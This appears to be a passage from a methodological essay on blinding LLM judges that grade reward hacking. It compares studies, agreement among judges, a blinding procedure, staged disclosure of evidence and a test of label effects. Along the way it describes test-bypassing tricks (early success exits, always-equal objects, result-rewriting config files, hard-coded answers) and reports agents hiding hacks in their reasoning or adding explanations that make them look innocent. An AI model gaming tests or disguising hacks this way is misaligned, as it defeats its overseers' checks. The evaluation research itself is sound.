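Opus's pooled flip rates in the main experiment, 38% harmful and 65% helpful, give almost the same threshold for a judge that is right 90% of the time. But the gains and losses are about twice as large. The judge loses 1.7 points of accuracy if the earlier verdict is right 80% of the time, and gains 2.4 points if that verdict is right 90% of the time.

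The assumption most likely to fail is that the errors are unrelated. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If two graders make the same mistakes, the earlier verdict can correct the judge less often. For two graders who are each right 90% of the time, the gain would shrink from 1.1 points to 0.6 if both were wrong on 5% of runs instead of the 1% expected from unrelated errors. Kawada and Kellis found that models more readily adopt wrong answers that they already consider likely, so an earlier judge's natural mistakes may cause more harmful flips than a planted note.

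The flip rates may not transfer to judging reward hacking either. They come from one judge that assessed task success and was shown notes that claimed an expert's authority and always contradicted its verdict. They also average over false claims of failure and false claims of success, which were not equally harmful. Overall accuracy may be the wrong target when hacks are rare.

Seeing the earlier verdict makes the judge itself more accurate, but more errors go uncaught if people review only the disagreements. With the flip rates used here and no guard instruction, two graders who are each right 90% of the time would both be wrong on 26 of 1,000 runs, compared with 10 if they worked independently. Reviewers who settled every disagreement correctly would then get 97.4% of verdicts right instead of 99.0%.

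## How evaluations withhold information from their judges

Researchers who study reward hacking differ widely in what they let a judge see. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used one of the strictest designs in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a study of whether coding agents pick up hacks from each other. They used a fixed rule to decide whether a program was a hack, and used a judge only to classify the reasoning that came with the program. The table compares this design with five others.

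| Study | What the judge sees | What it doesn't see | What the choice does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | The task and the agent's messages and tool calls | The dataset, type of hack, reference label, how the example was produced and how the label was checked | Protects the verdict |
| *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Training step, prompt, answer, overall score and task rubric | The unbiased score, the planted bonus, reference labels and other detectors' findings | Both protects the verdict and supplies evidence |
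| *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* | The answer, a description of the environment and a general definition of reward hacking | The specific loophole | Both |
| *BAITBENCH*, first judge | The agent's files and actions, the public and hidden scores, and the planted shortcut | No exclusions stated | Supplies evidence |
| *BAITBENCH*, second judge | The run's evidence, and the fact that an earlier judge flagged it | No exclusions stated | Supplies evidence but adds a cue |
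| *Incident-Arena* | The agent's run, with task information in the rubric | No exclusions stated | Supplies evidence, possibly with a cue |
| Hu and colleagues | The agent's reasoning about a confirmed hack | Not applicable, since a fixed rule decides whether it was a hack | Protects the verdict |

### How much to say about the scorer

The records in Quan and colleagues' benchmark show whether someone deliberately prompted the behaviour, and some include a written description of the hack. Either could give away the label, so the judges saw only the transcript. But a judge then learns how the scorer works only if the transcript mentions it. For example, a recommendation letter full of superlatives just looks badly written unless the judge knows that the scorer counts positive words.

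School of Reward Hacks, one of the datasets in the benchmark, comes with a description of the cheat for each task. A judge given this description and an example hack would have the evidence it needs to recognise that cheat, but it might overlook a different cheat or flag an honest answer that resembles the example. Giving the judge this information would be reasonable when counting how often a known cheat occurs, but a poor choice when looking for new cheats.

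*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* withholds only some information from the judge. In its coding environment, a model could pass by redefining the function that runs the tests. The judge read a description of the environment that didn't mention this loophole. If the judge had known about it, it could have searched for that one trick, and its accuracy would have been little evidence of how well it detects loopholes that nobody has found yet.

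The judge's verdicts still depended on some information about the environment, because the researchers set the threshold so that the judge would flag 5% of legitimate answers in a validation set from that environment. This doesn't reveal the hack, but anyone using the method in a new environment would first need labelled answers from it.

The detectors in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* saw the overall score that the model was trained on, because someone monitoring real training would have it too. The researchers tested whether the score helped by running two monitors that differed only in whether they saw it. Both missed the hacking in three of six training runs. In the other three, their estimates of when the hacking began were off by a total of 217 steps without the score and 300 with it. Three runs are too few to show that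 the score did harm, but it clearly didn't help much.

The same researchers gave the training runs neutral names, from "run_a" to "run_f". They also built a detector with tools that look for signs of known shortcuts, which the general coding agents in the comparison lacked. If the researchers designed those tools with the six runs in mind, the tools may have given the detector some information about the answers, despite the list of exclusions.

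### When judges disagree about the same runs

*Incident-Arena* is a benchmark of 20 tasks in which agents repair broken software systems. Automatic checks decide whether a repair worked, and a judge separately gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Runs that score at least 0.3 count as suspicious, and those that score at least 0.85 count as "exploit" runs. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra as the main judge and compared it with three others on the 2,272 runs that all four had scored.

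The judges flagged very different shares of the runs. GPT-6 Astra put 68.3% in one of the two flagged categories, compared with 28.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 20.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15.0% for Claude Opus 5. The researchers attribute the differences to the task information in the rubric.

The published figures limit how often two judges could have agreed. If one judge calls 85.0% of runs honest and another calls 31.7% honest, they can agree on "honest" for at most 31.7% of runs. Adding the limits for all three categories gives the highest possible agreement for each pair of judges. Rank correlation measures how similarly two judges order the runs by suspicion, and 1 means the same order.

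| Pair of judges | Same category | Highest possible | Cohen's kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 94.8% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Opus 5 and Gemini | 82.5% | 86.6% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Opus 5.5 and Gemini | 87.7% | 91.8% | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Opus 5 and Astra | 44.4% | 46.7% | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Opus 5.5 and Astra | 51.0% | 51.9% | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Gemini and Astra | 58.8% | 60.1% | 0.31 | 0.64 |

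Astra agreed with each of the other judges almost as often as its higher flag rate allowed. Its low kappas therefore come mostly from its higher scores, not from disagreement about which runs are suspicious. All four judges used the same grading pipeline, so the task information can explain the gap only if it affected Astra more strongly than the others. Running the four judges with and without that information would show whether it did. Using labelled runs to set a separate threshold for each judge would probably remove much of the disagreement.

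### Taking the verdict away from the judge

Hu and colleagues avoided this problem for the main verdict by using a fixed rule. They looked for three known tricks: ending the test program early with a success code, returning an object that equals anything it is compared with, and adding a configuration file that rewrites failed results. A program counted as a hack only if it contained one of these tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter test that the tricks couldn't bypass. Labels and earlier verdicts can't influence this rule. But it covers only three tricks, and the researchers note that some of their models also hard-coded test answers, which the rule doesn't count.

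The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then decided whether the agent's reasoning admitted the trick, hid it or presented it as legitimate. The judge can know that the program was a hack here, because the question assumes it. For two of the four models, the reasoning hid or disguised nearly all of the hacks, so a judge that relied on the reasoning to find them would have missed most of them.

Hu and colleagues also checked the rule's labels by hand and compared the judge's labels with those of people and other judges. The rubric study shows well how to keep such human labels independent. Five of its authors each labelled 120 answers for how clearly they showed the planted shortcut. They saw the prompt, the answer and a definition of the shortcut, but not the score, the training step, the detectors' predictions or each other's labels. The researchers also shuffled the answers so that the order didn't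 reveal which came from before the hacking began. All five gave the same label to 85 answers, and only one of the 35 disagreements spanned the whole three-point scale.

### A procedure for blinding a judge

The following procedure combines these practices with the experimental findings on labels and earlier verdicts.

1. **List every input.** Print the complete text that the judge receives for several runs, because a template may not show what the software inserts. Include file paths, run identifiers, dates and the judge's instructions. If the judge has tools, also list the folders it can open.

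2. **Keep what bears on the agent's conduct.** This normally includes the task, the agent's instructions, its actions and their results. Keep scores and details of the scorer if the rubric depends on them.

3. **Remove the cues.** These include reference labels, other graders' verdicts, the type of hack, the name of the experimental condition, the agent model's name and any consequences of the verdict. A warning to ignore them is a weaker substitute, since it didn't remove every effect in the experiments.

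4. **Replace identifying names consistently.** A path such as "runs/claude/hack-prompt/07" could become "runs/4183". Use random numbers, since consecutive ones can reveal which runs belong together, and store the key where the judge can't open it. Make the same kinds of replacement in every condition, or the edits themselves become a cue.

5. **Check what remains.** Search the edited transcripts for the removed names. Then have a separate model guess each run's condition and agent, and read the passages it relied on. An earlier paraphrasing experiment left references to the removed instruction in many transcripts.

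6. **Randomise the order and mix the conditions.** If a second judge reviews flagged runs, add some runs that the first judge cleared. Otherwise the second judge's prompt can give away the earlier verdict just by describing its job, even if it never shows the verdict.

7. **Grade each run in a fresh context.** The judge shouldn't see its own verdicts on other runs, and a judge with tools should start from a clean copy of the files.

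8. **Record the verdict before revealing anything else.** Store the judge's reasons and suspicion score with it, and don't overwrite them if the judge later changes its mind.

Step 4 needs care because a model's name can be evidence. Before building *BAITBENCH*, its researchers experimented with PostTrainBench, where an agent has to improve a small language model by training it. The rules forbid downloading a version that someone else has already trained to follow instructions. Replacing every model name in the transcript would erase the proof that an agent had broken this rule, so researchers should replace the agent's name but keep the names of the files it downloaded.

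The sixth step matters for studies that refine their labels in several rounds. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) used the model GLM-5 to label short passages in agent transcripts as hacking or not. Its labels matched human ones with an F1 score of 0.784. For one method, a judge then reviewed the passages labelled as hacking, because some only discussed a hack that the agent went on to reject. This second review can remove false alarms but can't recover hacks that GLM-5 missed. Adding some unflagged passages would show how many hacks GLM-5 missed, and a passage's inclusion would no longer signal to the judge that it had been flagged.

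### Revealing information in stages

Some information is both useful and biasing, so hiding it permanently would be a mistake. In forensics, for example, a fingerprint examiner eventually has to look at the suspect's print, but studying it first may lead the examiner to see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene.

Linear sequential unmasking, which the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, deals with this by fixing the order in which examiners see the evidence. The examiner analyses the crime-scene print and records what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. They can revise the first analysis afterwards, but only within limits, and they must record each change. Dror and Kukucka extended the method in 2021 to forensic decisions that don't involve comparing two samples. Their version orders information by how relevant, objective and potentially biasing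 it is.

A judge of reward hacking could work through a run in the same way:

| Stage | New information | What the judge records |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | The transcript, final files and rubric | An independent verdict |
| 2 | Hidden-test results and the scorer's records | Whether the conduct produced the score |
| 3 | A description of the known loophole | Whether the agent used it |
| 4 | Another grader's reasons, without the verdict | Which of the claims the judge could confirm |
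| 5 | The other grader's verdict | A final verdict, with reasons for any change |

The hidden-test results belong in the first stage if judges can't apply the rubric without them. Evaluators should always calculate agreement between judges from the verdicts given before stage 4, because later verdicts aren't independent.

If the judges in *BAITBENCH* had recorded a verdict based on the code and the agent's actions before they saw the hidden scores, the gap between public and hidden scores would have been an independent test of that verdict.

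If a model judge receives information in stages within one conversation, it can see its first verdict and may stick to it. Researchers can avoid this by also grading the run in a new conversation that contains all the information from the start. Comparing the two final verdicts would show whether the order mattered. The second grading takes more computing, so it makes sense mainly for close calls and for runs where the verdict affects a published result.

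### Testing whether a label matters

Researchers who can't remove a label, or who want to check whether old results are reliable, can measure the label's effect directly. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a judge normally sees an earlier judge's verdict. The researchers take 200 runs and toss a coin for each one to assign it the label "hack" or "clean". They then grade every run three times in fresh contexts:

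1. without a label;
2. without a label again;
3. with the random label, presented as the earlier verdict.

In the first pass, the judge's verdict happens to match the assigned label in 100 runs and contradict it in the other 100. The researchers count how many verdicts change in the second and third passes, and whether each change is towards or away from the label. They do this even for the second pass, when the judge hasn't seen the label.

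| Compared with the first pass | Second pass, no label | Third pass, random label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verdicts that flip towards the label | 8 | 24 |
| Verdicts that flip away from it | 7 | 3 |
| All flips | 15 | 27 |
| Net flips towards the label | 1 | 21 |
| Verdicts that match the label | 101 | 121 |

Fifteen verdicts flipped when the researchers simply repeated the grading, so the 27 flips in the third pass can't all be attributed to the label. The label's effect is the difference in net flips, 21 − 1 = 20 runs, which raised agreement with the label by 10 percentage points.

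To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers compare the second and third verdicts on each run. Suppose only the third verdict matches the label on 27 runs, and only the second matches it on 7. If the label had no effect, each of these 34 runs would be equally likely to fall in either group. A split at least this uneven would then happen about 8 times in 10,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is roughly 4.5 to 15.5 points.

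The effect on a measured hack rate is twice as large. Let h₁ be the share of runs that the judge flags when the label is "hack", and h₀ the share when it is "clean". With half the runs in each group:

agreement with the label = ½h₁ + ½(1 − h₀) = ½ + ½(h₁ − h₀)

So 10 points of extra agreement correspond to a 20-point difference in the share of runs flagged. If every run in one experimental condition were labeled "hack" and every run in the other were labeled "clean", the labels alone could create a difference that large.

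The net count may not reveal that a judge becomes harsher whenever it sees an earlier verdict, whatever that verdict is, because the added harshness would push some verdicts towards the random label and others away from it. The researchers should therefore also compare the share of runs flagged in each of the three passes and, if people have labelled the runs, count harmful and helpful flips separately.

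A test of 200 runs can miss a real effect. With as much random variation as in the example, it would reliably detect only effects of about 8 points or more on agreement, or 16 points or more on the share flagged. Detecting effects half as large would take about 800 runs. So finding no significant difference in 200 runs is not a good reason to keep showing the label.

Researchers can use the same test for other fields by randomly swapping the names of models or experimental conditions. They should change only the label, not the agent's instructions.

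### What blinding cannot hide

An agent's style remains after its name is removed, and some judges favour their own model family even when names are hidden. In *Incident-Arena*, GPT-6 Astra was both the main judge and one of the ten agents. Hiding which runs were its own might not have stopped it from treating them differently. A judge unrelated to any of the agents is a useful comparison, though it can have biases of its own.

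Agents also differ in how they describe their hacks. For *BAITBENCH*, a model classified what the agents wrote in runs that both main judges had flagged. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its flagged runs and explicitly questioned its validity in 1.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43.2% and 34.7%. If such remarks sway the judge, they will distort a comparison between the two models even when the judge doesn't know their names.

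Even the layout of a file can reveal the experimental condition. In one *BAITBENCH* experiment, agents had to record whether they considered each of their attempts valid. Their logs had six columns instead of the usual four, so a judge that saw a log could tell which group the run was in. Removing the two extra columns would hide the group, but it would also delete the agent's assessment, which might show that the agent knew it was cheating.

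Some agents' explanations also seem to make their hacks look more innocent. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, researchers penalized models during training whenever a judge detected a hack. These models added explanations after the code in 29% of their hacks, compared with 5% for models trained without the judge. They printed labeled test results in 21%, compared with 5%. The judge was slightly less accurate on hacks with these features, but the correlations were tiny (about −0.03). The evidence that the models wrote more of this text is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fooled the judge.

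Explanations can become more convincing without training against a judge. Hu and colleagues gave a series of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents hard tasks, with each agent using the previous one's programs as examples. The first examples came from another model that had learned to end the tests early. As the trick passed from agent to agent, the justifications for it became more common and more persuasive.

The agent's comments and explanations can also be evidence, so researchers can have the judge grade a run twice, once with them and once without. If the verdicts differ, a person can check whether the agent's account matches what its code does.
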